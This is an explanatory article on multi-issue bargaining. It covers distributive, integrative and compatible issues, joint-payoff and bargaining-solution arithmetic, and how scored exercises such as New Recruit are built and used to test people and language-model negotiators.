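# Multi-issue bargaining with distributive, integrative and compatible issues, and its use in testing people and AI agents

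## Bargaining over several issues at once

Multi-issue bargaining is negotiation in which the parties settle several matters in a single agreement. A union contract, for example, covers hours and safety as well as wages. Since the 1960s, experimenters have studied this kind of bargaining with scored exercises. Two players each privately learn how many points every possible term is worth to them. They then bargain, and the experimenter compares their deal with the others they could have made. Researchers now use similar exercises to test negotiating software and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

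### A job offer in points

Suppose a company wants to hire a candidate, and the two have to agree on the salary, the starting date and the city where the candidate will work. Each of these is an *issue*, and the values an issue can take are its *options*. A *package* is a proposal with one option for every issue. Three issues with three options each make 27 possible packages, and eight issues with five options each make 390,625.

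Each party also has a *payoff table*, a private list of the points it gets for each option. Here are two such tables side by side, with made-up numbers.

| Issue | Option | Candidate's points | Company's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $90,000 | 0 | 40 |
| | $95,000 | 20 | 20 |
| | $100,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Starting date | 1 June | 0 | 60 |
| | 1 July | 10 | 30 |
| | 1 August | 20 | 0 |
| City | Boston | 0 | 0 |
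| | Chicago | 10 | 10 |
| | Denver | 20 | 20 |

Salary is a *distributive issue*, because whatever one side gains on it, the other loses. The starting date is an *integrative issue*, because the two sides want opposite things but one cares much more than the other, which leaves room for a trade. Designers usually include at least two integrative issues, one that matters more to each side. The city is a *compatible issue*, because both sides prefer Denver, though they may not know that they agree.

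Each side's *no-deal payoff* is the value of what it gets if the talks fail. Suppose the candidate has another offer worth 35 points and the company has a second-choice applicant also worth 35. Negotiators call such a fallback a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). The packages that both sides prefer to no deal make up the *bargaining zone*, or ZOPA ("zone of possible agreement"). Ten of the 27 packages in this example fall inside it.

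Negotiators in a hurry might split the difference on every issue and agree on $95,000, 1 July and Chicago. The candidate gets 40 points and the company 60, for a *joint payoff* (the sum of the two) of 100. Both do better than with no deal, but $100,000, 1 June and Denver would have given the candidate 60 and the company 80. Each side would gain 10 of its extra 20 points from the city, because both prefer Denver to Chicago. The other 10 would come from trading salary against the start date. The candidate would gain 20 points on salary and lose 10 on the date, while the company would lose 20 on salary and gain 30 on the date.

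An agreement is *Pareto-efficient* if no other package would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The Denver deal is efficient, but the split-the-difference deal is not. Efficiency is a fairly weak requirement. The company's ideal package of $90,000, 1 June and Denver is also efficient and has the same joint payoff as the Denver deal, 140, but it gives the candidate only 20 points and a good reason to reject it. The package of $100,000, 1 July and Denver is efficient even though its joint payoff is only 120, because any change that helped the company would hurt the candidate.

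### Why a package differs from a price

If the two bargain over salary alone, without the date and the city, every possible agreement divides the same 40 points, so every agreement is Pareto-efficient, however lopsided. The only things that can go wrong are that one side gets a small share or that the two fail to reach a deal both would have preferred to none. Max Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, gives haggling over jewelry in a bazaar as an example and thinks only a small percentage of negotiations are like this.

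Bargaining over a package adds a third way to fail, which is much harder to notice. The parties can reach an agreement that they prefer to no deal, and may even be pleased with, but miss one that would have given them more points in total. In the example, they lost 40 of a possible 140 points, and neither could have worked this out from one payoff table. When Bazerman asked executives why they had missed the good trades in a simulated negotiation, they said they hadn't known such trades were possible.

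When price is the only issue, a bargainer asked for one more concession can only accept the loss or risk the deal. When several issues are open, the bargainer can also agree in exchange for something on an issue that matters more, as Bazerman recommends. The choice on one issue also affects the bargaining zone for the others. If the candidate and the company had committed themselves to Boston, which both like least, only one of the nine remaining packages would be better than no deal for both of them. If they had committed to Denver, six would. A mistake on an issue where both sides agree can therefore make their disagreements harder to settle.

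### From integration to creating value

Negotiation scholars usually trace the idea that a settlement can do better than splitting the difference to Mary Parker Follett's *Constructive Conflict* (1925), a paper given at a conference on personnel administration. Follett named three ways of dealing with conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives up something to have peace. In integration, the parties find a solution that satisfies both sides' desires, so neither sacrifices anything. In her example, another reader in a small room of the Harvard library wanted the window open, and Follett wanted it shut. The other reader wanted more air, and Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off her, so they opened a window in the next room, where no one was sitting.

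Follett objected to compromise for two reasons. People who have given up part of what they wanted will eventually try to get the rest, so the conflict comes back in some other form. And people who expect to compromise inflate their demands, which hides what they want. She reported that in a Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid workers were earning $8 or $9 a week and two of their representatives asked for a minimum of $22.40, which left the employers no nearer to knowing what the workers thought they ought to have.

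The two readers in the window example came up with an option that had not been under discussion, rather than trading a loss on one thing for a gain on another. A payoff table fixes the options in advance, so a scored exercise can show whether people find the good packages on a list, but it is little evidence of whether they could have invented a better one. Amy Cohen (2020), in *A Labor Theory of Negotiation*, a history of the concept, sees a wider gap between Follett and later theorists. On her reading, Follett wanted workers and managers to come to want common ends, and expected people's valuations to change as they dealt with one another. Later theorists assumed that the parties arrive with their preferences already formed, as scored exercises do. Follett also did not think that integration was always possible, and Cohen quotes her example of two sons who both want the old family home.

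Richard Walton and Robert McKersie gave the distinction between distributive and integrative bargaining its lasting form in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965). Part of the book drew on talks between the United Automobile Workers and the International Harvester Company. Walsh's *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years* recounts that McKersie asked to sit in on the union's internal meetings. A union official refused but agreed to brief him after each one, and McKersie held similar interviews on the company's side. He and Walton also studied transcripts of labor negotiations. They identified four processes in any negotiation. Two of them, distributive and integrative bargaining, concern the terms. The other two are attitudinal structuring, in which the parties manage their relationship, and intraorganizational bargaining, in which each side settles its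 own internal disagreements.

Cohen notes that Walton and McKersie acknowledged Follett's work as "pioneering and impressionistic" and then turned it into something that could be graphed. They used the word "issue" more narrowly than later researchers do. For them, an issue had a fixed total value to divide, while a "problem" was an agenda item whose total value depended on how the parties handled it. They also described an exchange in which each side pushes for what it values most and the other side loses least by conceding. They called this utility matching, but it is now usually called logrolling.

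Like any joint payoff, the one Walton and McKersie used adds one person's gains to another's. Economists had argued since the 1930s that nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. Walton and McKersie accepted this in theory but thought such comparisons "difficult but essential" in practice. Designers of scored exercises avoid the problem by stipulating that both parties' payoffs are in the same points. Outside the laboratory, Pareto efficiency is the safer standard, because it depends only on whether each party is better off in its own judgment.

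*From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* (Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar, 2015) argues that Walton and McKersie meant tough and cooperative bargaining as the ends of a spectrum, and that almost no real negotiation lies wholly at either end. Many readers of the 1965 book had taken them as two styles to choose between. The job offer fits the spectrum view, because even after the parties have agreed on Denver and 1 June, they still have to settle the salary, and each step of $5,000 moves 20 points from one to the other.

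### Into the laboratory

Social psychologists meanwhile began studying bargaining in the laboratory. Thompson, Neale and Sinaceur (2004), in *The Evolution of Cognition and Biases in Negotiation Research*, name Harold Kelley and Dean Pruitt among the leaders of this early work, which examined bargainers' moves and countermoves, hopes and expectations. Kelley in the 1960s, and Pruitt with Steven Lewis in the 1970s, gave pairs of people private payoff tables covering several items and had them negotiate an agreement. Some items were worth more to one side than to the other, so the pairs could gain by trading, and the experimenters could measure how much of the available joint payoff each pair achieved. Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, later listed such trading, known as logrolling, as one of several methods. Another was "nonspecific compensation", in which one party gets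 what it wants and compensates the other with something unrelated.

*Negotiation*, a review by Bazerman, Curhan and colleagues (2000), criticizes the social psychology of those decades. Hundreds of studies had examined factors such as personality, deadlines and power, but the reviewers judged that the results mostly matched what anyone would have guessed. They blamed the lack of a clear standard of good bargaining against which to measure people's behavior. That seems a little unfair to the payoff-table experiments, which had such a standard built in, though the field did go on to measure behavior against it.

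The turning point in their account is Howard Raiffa's 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation*. Before Raiffa, advice on bargaining came mainly from game theory, which analyzed fully rational players on both sides. Raiffa set out to advise one negotiator on dealing with an opponent as people actually behave, including their mistakes. Such advice requires knowing how people bargain, and psychologists spent the next two decades studying this, especially where people fall short of the best available outcome. Raiffa also proposed the "post-settlement settlement", in effect a practical test of Pareto efficiency. As Bazerman describes it, the parties sign a deal and then hire a third party to look for one that both like better. Either side can veto the new proposal and keep the original.

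David Lax and James Sebenius introduced the terms that most business schools now teach. In *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986) they replaced "integrative" with *creating value*, and used *claiming value* to mean getting a good share for oneself. Economists often assumed that people would keep trading until only the division was left to argue about. Lax and Sebenius replied, in Cohen's summary, that bargainers lack information about each other and have reasons to misrepresent what they want. The job offer shows how creating and claiming value conflict. A candidate who admits that the starting date hardly matters makes the trade easy to find, but also reveals that the company need not offer much in return for a 1 June start.

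Lax and Sebenius also listed sources of joint gains. The first was differences between the parties in how they value things, their forecasts, their attitudes to risk and delay, and what they can do. They added economies of scale and, as a separate source, shared interests.

By 1990, experimenters were testing shared interests separately. That year, Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie's *Social perception in negotiation* reported two studies of what negotiators believe about the other side. Thompson and Hastie distinguished the error of believing that the other party's interests are wholly opposed to one's own from the error of missing an interest that the two parties share completely. The two errors appeared to be unrelated. Bazerman also credits Thompson with an eight-issue simulation in which two of the issues were compatible. Others may have scored compatible issues earlier, but this work made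 them a standard third kind, alongside distributive and integrative issues.

Compatible issues gave experimenters a cleaner test. When two people miss a trade, one of them may have been holding out for a larger share. A compatible issue requires no trade or sacrifice, so a pair that settles on Chicago when both wanted Denver has almost certainly misread the situation or tried to be strategic. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, pooled 32 experiments on such outcomes.

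## What makes an issue distributive, integrative or compatible

Whether an issue is distributive, integrative or compatible depends on the points in the two payoff tables, not on its subject. If the candidate in the job offer had family in Boston and the company badly needed someone in Denver, the two would be in conflict over the city. Exact definitions require a little algebra. Researchers use the word "integrative" sometimes for a single issue and sometimes for a whole negotiation, so its meaning also has to be specified.

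### Adding up the points

Scored exercises usually work out a party's payoff one issue at a time and add up the results. For a package x that picks option x₁ on the first issue, x₂ on the second and so on, the payoff is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ).

Each u is a party's rating of the options on one issue, from 0 for its least favorite to 1 for its favorite. Each w is the weight of that issue, which is the number of points the party gains by getting its favorite option instead of its least favorite. The candidate's weights are 40 for salary, 20 for the starting date and 20 for the city. The company's weights are 40 for salary, 60 for the starting date and 20 for the city.

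Adding up payoffs in this way assumes that the value of an option on one issue doesn't depend on what the parties choose on the others. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a study of language models negotiating job contracts, states this assumption explicitly, but real contracts often violate it. A moving allowance is worth a lot to the candidate if the job is in Denver and nothing if it is in the candidate's home town, so nobody could classify that issue before knowing the city. Deal-breakers are another exception. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a negotiation benchmark built on business-school exercises, assigns a payoff of minus infinity to any terms that a party won't accept under any circumstances, so no gain on other issues can make up for them. Where payoffs do add up, each issue can sensibly be analysed separately.

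### The definitions

An issue is distributive if the two parties' points add up to the same total at every option, as with the 40 points for salary in the job offer. An issue is compatible if both parties rank its options in the same order, even if their points differ. If Denver were worth 20 points to the candidate and 200 to the company, the city would still be a compatible issue. Agreeing on any option below the shared favorite would be what Thompson and Hrebec call a lose-lose outcome.

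The starting date fits neither definition. The parties rank the three dates in opposite orders, but their combined points fall from 60 on 1 June to 40 on 1 July and 20 on 1 August. If they were bargaining over the date alone, every date would be Pareto-efficient, just as every salary is, and the candidate would have no reason to accept 1 June. An early start benefits both sides only if the company can offer the candidate a concession on another issue in return.

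Integrative potential therefore requires at least two opposed issues that the parties weight differently relative to each other. Salary matters twice as much as the date to the candidate (40 points against 20) but only two-thirds as much to the company (40 against 60). If the date moves a tenth of the way toward 1 June, the candidate loses 2 points and the company gains 6. A tenth of the salary range is worth 4 points to either of them. Both therefore gain if the company raises the salary in return by more than a twentieth of the range but less than three-twentieths. Had salary mattered twice as much as the date to both, those two limits would have been equal, and no such trade could have benefited both. Salary is a distributive issue, but it is part of this trade because the company uses it to compensate the candidate for moving the date.

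Another advantage of comparing relative weights is that the comparison doesn't depend on the size of a point. If the designer multiplied all the company's points by ten, the company's preferences would stay the same, but the salary total would no longer be constant. The distinction between distributive and integrative issues is therefore meaningful only when both tables use a common unit. Rescaling can't change whether two parties rank the options in the same order or in reverse.

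A definition of positive-sum bargaining based on total payoffs can include purely distributive games. Zhu and colleagues define the "total pie" as the sum of the two parties' surpluses, where a surplus is what a party gets minus its no-deal payoff. They call bargaining over several issues positive-sum if one feasible outcome has a larger total pie than another and leaves neither party worse off than with no deal. If one party's points are doubled in a game with two purely distributive issues, the total pie grows whenever that party gets more. The game then qualifies as positive-sum, even though the parties never both prefer one package to another. A larger total is therefore weaker evidence of mutual gain than it seems, though this hardly matters in realistic scenarios, where the parties' priorities differ.

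### Two uses of "integrative"

Teaching materials tend to call single issues integrative. *Negotiator's Dilemma*, a set of slides from a 2014 MIT course on power and negotiation, sorts the issues in a job negotiation into distributive, compatible and integrative ones. The bonus is integrative because the gap between the best and worst options is worth 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter. For vacation time, these values are reversed. The slides raise the question of whether such issues are zero-sum, since one side's gain is the other's loss. That is true of each issue on its own, but both sides can do better by trading one issue for the other. Splitting both down the middle gives each side 2,800 points, while giving the candidate the whole bonus and the recruiter the shortest vacation gives each side 4,000.

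*Conflict Strength* (Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2022) labels single issues the same way. One of its examples is Pruitt and Lewis's 1975 exercise, in which a buyer and a seller negotiate prices for iron, coal and sulfur. The range of iron prices is worth $2,000 to the buyer and $800 to the seller, and coal is the reverse, so the paper classes both as integrative. Sulfur is worth $1,200 to each and counts as distributive.

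*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the word "integrative" to the whole game. Each issue is either distributive or compatible, and a game is integrative if the players weight the issues differently. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are sharing a pizza. Alice is much hungrier than Bob and slightly prefers a thin crust, while Bob loves a thick one, so Bob can give up some slices in return for a thicker crust. On this usage, a game made up entirely of distributive issues can be integrative, which would seem contradictory under the MIT slides' use of the terms.

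Calling a whole game integrative is closer to the mathematics, since a trade takes two issues. Calling a single issue integrative is a convenient shorthand, and it does no harm when there is another issue to trade it against, but it can mislead when there isn't. In the experiment in *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), people playing a tenant negotiated a rental agreement with GPT-4, which played the landlord, over one, three, five or seven issues. The paper describes all of these issues as integrative and equally weighted, but the one-issue version left nothing to trade. The weights were also unequal, because the ranges of points differed. The monthly rent was worth up to 90 points to the tenant and 105 to the landlord, while the length of the lease was worth up to 100 to the tenant and 90 to the landlord. Small differences like these make trades possible when there are several issues.

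The experiment also tested a display that estimated what the landlord would accept. People using it reached deals 12.4 points closer to the efficient frontier when there were seven issues, but only 0.09 points closer when there was one. The paper attributes this difference to complexity, but part of the reason may be that two parties bargaining over a single opposed issue can't reach an inefficient deal.

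### Borderline cases

Sometimes only one party cares about an issue. In an example from the MIT slides, one person has ten oranges, can't eat oranges and loves apples. The other has ten apples and likes both fruits equally. In any efficient outcome the second person gets all the oranges, because they are useless to the first, but any division of the apples is efficient. An even swap would give the first person everything they wanted and leave the second no better off. If the first person admitted that the oranges were worthless to them, the second might offer a single apple for all ten and end up with nineteen pieces of fruit. A one-sided issue is better seen as an extreme case of an integrative issue than as a compatible one, because one party has no preference about it and loses nothing by conceding it. If that party hides its indifference, it can still get something in return for the concession.

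In other cases the option with the highest joint payoff is neither party's favorite. In *From Overload to Convergence*, one issue is which utilities the rent includes. The seven options run from none to everything, and the tenant's points rise from 5 to 110 while the landlord's fall from 95 to 20. The joint total is 100 at the landlord's favorite option and 130 at the tenant's, but the sixth option has the highest total, 135. The paper says that a pair settling on the middle option falls 15 points short of this maximum. The arithmetic is correct, but moving from the middle option to the sixth gains the tenant 45 points and loses the landlord 30. The landlord should refuse the move unless the tenant makes a concession on another issue that gains the landlord more than 30 points, and the tenant should make that concession only if it loses the tenant fewer than 45.

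The best option can also fall in the middle because the two sides' interests partly overlap. Suppose the candidate would most like to start on 1 July and the company would prefer 1 August, but both think 1 June is too early and 1 September too late. Their interests are compatible at the ends of the range and opposed in between, so a negotiator who treated the whole issue as either one would make a mistake.

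### The largest joint payoff from opposed issues

For opposed issues whose payoffs change evenly from one option to the next, a short formula gives the largest possible joint payoff. Scale Alice's weights a₁, a₂, … so that they add up to 1, and do the same with Bob's weights b₁, b₂, …. Let xᵢ be the share of issue i that goes Alice's way, from 0 to 1. Alice gets aᵢxᵢ from that issue and Bob gets bᵢ(1 − xᵢ), so together they get

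bᵢ + (aᵢ − bᵢ)xᵢ.

If Alice's weight is larger, this is greatest when she gets the whole issue. If Bob's is larger, it is greatest when he does. If the weights are equal, the division makes no difference to the sum. What happens on one issue doesn't affect the calculation for another, so the largest joint payoff is

max(a₁, b₁) + max(a₂, b₂) + … + max(aₙ, bₙ).

If Alice's weights on the two issues are (0.7, 0.3) and Bob's are (0.3, 0.7), their maximum combined score is 1.4. They reach it when each takes the issue that matters more to them and gets 0.7. Splitting both issues evenly would give each of them 0.5.

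Davidson and colleagues derive the formula in an appendix and give its two extreme cases. If the parties have identical weights, the maximum is 1 and trading gains nothing. If Alice cares only about one issue and Bob only about the other, the maximum is 2 and both get everything they want. In between, the gain from trading is half the sum of the gaps between the parties' weights on each issue. In the example, both gaps are 0.4, so the gain is 0.4.

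Davidson and colleagues then argue, incorrectly, that the parties can always divide the largest joint payoff equally, so that half of it is the most both can get. This works with mirror-image weights like those above, but it fails if Alice's weights are (0.9, 0.1) and Bob's are (0.5, 0.5). The maximum is again 1.4, but they can reach it only if Alice takes all of the first issue and Bob all of the second, which gives her 0.9 and him 0.5. To equalize their payoffs, Alice has to give Bob part of the first issue, which lowers the total because she values that issue more than he does. The best equal division gives each of them about 0.64, so grading this pair against a target of 0.7 each would penalize them for missing an agreement that doesn't exist.

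The formula also depends on payoffs changing at a constant rate. Often the first part of a concession is worth more than the last, as the first week of vacation is worth more than the fifth. Suppose each party's payoff from an issue is its weight times the square root of the share it gets. With the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a complete trade still gives each party 0.7, but splitting both issues equally now gives each about 0.71. The best agreement lies between the two, with each party taking about 84 percent of the issue it cares about more and getting 0.76. The advice to trade rather than compromise therefore depends partly on payoffs changing at a constant rate, as they most often do in exercises.

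Majer and colleagues use a similar comparison to measure how much conflict a whole payoff table contains. They take the points one negotiator would get from the best joint agreement, from the middle option on every issue, and from winning everything. Their *conflict strength coefficient* is

1 − (joint optimum − compromise) / (individual optimum − compromise).

In Pruitt and Lewis's exercise, the three amounts are $2,600, $2,000 and $4,000, and the coefficient is 0.70. The coefficient is 1 when every issue is distributive and 0 when every issue is compatible. *Integrative Potential and Information Exchange as Antecedents of Joint Benefit* (1990) introduced an earlier measure of integrative potential.

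A single coefficient can't separate gains from trading from gains from shared interests. Majer and colleagues apply their coefficient to a 1999 exercise by Murnighan and others, in which a city planner and a developer negotiate over six issues, two of each kind. The "primarily distributive" version has a coefficient of 0.65. Its best joint agreement gives each side 1,600 points more than the compromise, but 1,500 of those points come from the two compatible issues and only 100 from trading. Without the compatible issues, the coefficient would be about 0.97.

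### What a compatible issue does to the optimum

The formula for the largest joint payoff doesn't cover compatible issues, because both parties can have all of a compatible issue at once. Davidson and colleagues give an example with two issues, the first compatible and the second opposed. Alice weights them 1 and 2, and Bob weights them 2 and 1. The researchers write that "it is not clear what an 'optimal' score means in this situation" and refer readers to the literature on cooperative bargaining. They don't work the example out, though it is small enough to do by hand.

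Scaled to add up to 1, Alice's weights are ⅓ and ⅔, and Bob's are ⅔ and ⅓. If both issues were opposed, this would be easy. Each party would take the issue it cared about more and get ⅔, which is both the largest joint payoff and an equal division. Now make the first issue compatible. Both parties take their favorite option on it, which gives Alice ⅓ and Bob ⅔ before they have started on the second. If Alice then gets a share y of the second issue, the payoffs are

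Alice: ⅓ + ⅔y  Bob: 1 − ⅓y.

(Davidson and colleagues call the second issue distributive, but it is worth twice as much to Alice as to Bob, so its joint payoff isn't constant.)

Every value of y from 0 to 1 is Pareto-efficient. The sum of their payoffs is largest when Alice gets all of the second issue, which gives her 1 and Bob ⅔. Their payoffs are equal when y = ⅔, which gives each of them 7/9. Another natural choice is to treat the compatible issue as settled and split the other one evenly, which gives Alice ⅔ and Bob ⅚.

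Economists have proposed general rules for choosing among efficient agreements, and the two best known disagree here. John Nash's solution, from 1950, picks the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their no-deal payoffs. If both parties get zero without a deal, that product is (⅓ + ⅔y)(1 − ⅓y). The product increases until y = 1, so the Nash solution gives Alice the whole second issue. Moving from equal payoffs to Alice's favorite agreement raises her payoff from 7/9 to 1, or by 29 percent, and lowers Bob's from 7/9 to ⅔, or by 14 percent. Nash's rule favors any change that multiplies one party's gain over no deal by a larger factor than it divides the other's.

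Bob might object that he gets nothing on the only issue in dispute. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its no-deal payoff. Alice and Bob could each gain at most 1, so they get equal payoffs of 7/9.

| Criterion | Alice's share of the second issue | Alice | Bob | Sum |
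|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1 | 1 | ⅔ | 1.67 |
| Nash | 1 | 1 | ⅔ | 1.67 |
| Equal payoffs | ⅔ | 7/9 | 7/9 | 1.56 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | ⅔ | 7/9 | 7/9 | 1.56 |
| Even split of the second issue | ½ | ⅔ | ⅚ | 1.50 |

The Nash solution gives the largest sum here partly by coincidence. If the designer tripled Bob's points, giving him the whole second issue would produce the largest sum. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would not change, since neither depends on the unit used to measure a party's points.

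Both solutions depend on what happens without a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a fallback worth ⅔. Giving Alice the whole second issue would now leave Bob with no gain, and the Nash solution moves to y = ¾, where Alice gets ⅚ and Bob gets ¾. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to the same point, because Alice could gain at most ⅓ over her fallback and Bob at most ⅙, and each gets half of that. *Modeling Integrative, Multiple Issue Bargaining*, whose mathematical model is equivalent to an axiomatic one of this general type, also finds that the outcome depends heavily on the parties' reference point.

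## How a payoff table that mixes the three is built and scored

Many business students first meet all three kinds of issue in New Recruit, an exercise that Margaret Neale wrote for the Dispute Resolution Research Center at Northwestern University. A recruiter and a job candidate have to agree on eight issues with five options each. Unzueta (2017), in *Linkage Lab 2016*, gives the points for both sides. The points change in equal steps from one option to the next, so the values for the first and last options are enough to reconstruct the tables.

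| Issue | Kind | Options | Candidate's points | Recruiter's points | Joint, middle option | Joint, best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing bonus | Integrative | 10% to 2% | 4,000 to 0 | 0 to 1,600 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Vacation | Integrative | 25 to 5 days | 1,600 to 0 | 0 to 4,000 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Moving expenses | Integrative | 100% to 60% | 3,200 to 0 | 0 to 800 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
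| Insurance | Integrative | Plan A to Plan E | 800 to 0 | 0 to 3,200 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Job assignment | Compatible | Division A to Division E | 0 to −2,400 | 0 to −2,400 | −2,400 | 0 |
| Location | Compatible | San Francisco to New York | 1,200 to 0 | 1,200 to 0 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Salary | Distributive | $90,000 to $82,000 | 0 to −6,000 | −6,000 to 0 | −6,000 | −6,000 |
| Starting date | Distributive | 1 June to 1 August | 2,400 to 0 | 0 to 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
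| Total | | | | | 4,800 | 13,200 |

### Where the 8,400 points come from

If the pair picks the middle option on every issue (a 6 percent bonus, 15 days of vacation, an $86,000 salary, Division C, Chicago and so on), each side gets 2,400 points. *Negotiator's Dilemma*, whose bonus and vacation figures come from this exercise, compares that deal with one that gives each side 6,600. In the better deal, the candidate gets the 10 percent bonus and full moving expenses, and in return the recruiter gets the shortest vacation and Plan E. The two sides choose Division A and San Francisco, which both prefer, and keep the middle options for salary and starting date.

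The joint payoff has risen by 8,400 points, from 4,800 to 13,200. Trading the bonus for vacation adds 2,400 points, and trading moving expenses for insurance adds another 2,400. The compatible issues, on which nobody has to give anything up, add 3,600 points, or 43 percent of the gain. The job assignment accounts for 2,400 of those points and the location for 1,200. Salary and starting date are distributive, so they add nothing.

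The distributive issues, salary and starting date, still determine how the total is divided. Once the other six issues are at their best joint options, the pair can settle these two in 25 ways, all worth 13,200 in total. Each side's payoff ranges from 2,400 to 10,800 across these deals. Even in the most lopsided deals, the side that gets less does as well as it would have by splitting every issue down the middle.

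A pair that settles on the middle option for every issue gets a joint payoff of 4,800. Choosing options at random would give the same joint payoff on average, because the middle option on each issue is worth the average of the five. A random choice would produce one of the 25 best packages only once in 15,625 tries on average.

Hur (2023) gives the range of individual totals in the exercise as −8,400 to 13,200. The upper limit can cause confusion because it is also the most that both sides can get together. The two maximums come from different deals, since a candidate who gets 13,200 leaves the recruiter with −4,800.

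### The designer's choices

Adding an issue to a table gives the parties more to trade, but also more to keep track of. New Recruit has 390,625 possible packages. Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, pooled studies covering 38,063 negotiations to see which effect is stronger. Joint gains didn't change significantly with the number of issues up to three, but fell beyond that. *From Overload to Convergence* found a similar turning point when people negotiated with GPT-4. On this evidence, New Recruit is hard partly because it has so many issues, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the players misread each other.

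The number of options has a smaller effect. With five options, every issue has an obvious middle option on which tired negotiators can settle. With an even number, there is no middle option. Majer and colleagues calculate the compromise in such a table as the midpoint between the two middle options, a point the negotiators themselves could not choose.

In New Recruit, the bonus is worth 2.5 times as much to the candidate as to the recruiter, and moving expenses are worth four times as much. Yet trading vacation for bonus adds as many points to the joint total as trading insurance for moving expenses, because the two sides' weights differ by 2,400 points on all four issues. Starting from the middle, the candidate gives up 800 points of vacation for 2,000 points of bonus, but only 400 points of insurance for 1,600 points of moving expenses. I expect candidates to accept the second exchange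 more readily because of its higher ratio, though it leaves them no better off than the first.

Majer and colleagues' conflict strength coefficient combines these choices in one number. They found versions of New Recruit with coefficients from 0.61 to 0.78, and the table above gives 0.61. The 68 published tasks they reviewed averaged 0.70. In tasks with higher coefficients, negotiators tended to achieve a smaller share of the possible gains over the compromise (r = −0.42), though the tasks also differed in other ways.

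Showing each player only their own payoff table is mostly enough to hide which kind each issue is. A candidate who loses 600 points for every step away from Division A can't tell from that whether the recruiter also wants Division A, wants Division E or doesn't care. Salary makes a good decoy because it has the widest range of points for each player, 6,000, and people expect to argue about it, even though arguing about it can't raise the joint payoff.

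A designer can also hide a trade by putting the two issues involved under different topics. In five experiments for a doctoral thesis, Warsitzka (2020) and coauthors studied negotiators who sorted a long list of issues into groups. People made better trades when the integrative issues were in the same group than when they were scattered. In New Recruit, a pair that groups issues by topic might discuss the bonus with the salary and the vacation with the starting date, and never think of exchanging bonus for vacation. *Negotiator's Dilemma* lists "thematic" packages among the common mistakes, along with a bias toward money.

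Another problem is that some students have heard the answers in advance, and reassigning the points helps with this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *New Recruit Negotiations* (2010) includes a variant called Overseas Transfer, in which the signing bonus is distributive, the starting date is integrative, and a company car replaces the city as a compatible issue.

Designers have paid much less attention to what happens without a deal. Only 2 of the 68 tasks that Majer and colleagues reviewed gave numerical payoffs for no deal. A similar eight-issue job negotiation from the business school INSEAD (2024) gives both sides 0 points if they fail to agree. But the recruiter's worst possible contract is worth 2,000 points, so on points alone the recruiter should accept any contract rather than walk away. This makes the exercise suitable for teaching people to find good trades, but a poor test of whether they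 can recognize a deal they should refuse.

The INSEAD exercise also requires the two sides to agree on all eight issues before they can sign. Other experiments allow partial deals, so the experimenters have to decide how to score an issue left open. Scoring open issues as zero would undermine New Recruit, because every salary option gives the two sides a combined score of −6,000 points, and they could gain 6,000 by leaving salary open.

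### Listing every package

If a payoff table is small enough, a designer can have a computer list every package to see which outcomes the players could reach. Urmi (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change*, did this for a hiring task based on New Recruit, with four issues and five options each, or 625 packages. Fifty pairs negotiated by chat for up to six rounds. Both parties started with an outside option worth 35 points. After the third round, one party learned that theirs had risen to 50, and the other party wasn't told. Urmi used the list of packages to choose both values.

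For each step up in salary, the candidate gains 6 points and the company's HR representative loses 3. For each extra step of vacation, the candidate gains 3 and HR loses 6, so the parties can trade salary for vacation. Each step up in bonus moves 3 points from HR to the candidate. Stock options differ from the other issues because the candidate gains 2 points per step and HR, according to the published formula, also gains 1.

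That makes stock options a compatible issue, although the paper describes the task only as a mix of distributive and integrative ones. The published formula may contain an error, but if so, the list of packages contained it too, because the reported range of HR's payoffs, from 11 to 63, matches what the formula gives. Listing the packages therefore confirmed the range but did not show whether each issue was of the intended kind. A designer can check that by comparing the option each side likes best on each issue.

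Feasible agreements remain after one party's outside option improves, as Urmi says, but the formulas show that there are far fewer of them. At the start, 178 of the 625 packages give both parties more than 35 points. Only 19 remain in the bargaining zone if the candidate's outside option rises to 50, and only 9 if HR's does instead. Most of these packages (12 of the 19 and 7 of the 9) include the maximum stock options, so a pair that has missed its shared interest in stock options has very few packages left to agree on.

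A list also shows that the lazy strategy of taking the middle option on every issue gives HR 37 points and the candidate 42. Both should accept that deal at the start, but a side whose outside option then improves should refuse it. The largest joint payoff is 97, against 79 for the middle options. It requires the top salary, the shortest vacation and the most stock options. With a suitable bonus, that deal is still acceptable to both sides whichever side's outside option improves.

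In larger tables, the best joint option on an issue can lie between the extremes. In New Recruit, a pair can reach 13,200 points by choosing extreme options without comparing the ones in between. The 16-issue rental task in *From Overload to Convergence* is designed to prevent this shortcut. Some payoffs rise steadily, some level off and some reverse, and the patterns vary so that neither side can work out the best joint option from its own table.

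On the utilities issue, the joint payoff peaks at the sixth of seven options. A pair that correctly notices that the tenant cares more about this issue can still go too far and choose the seventh, which gives the tenant only 10 more points than the sixth and the landlord 15 fewer.

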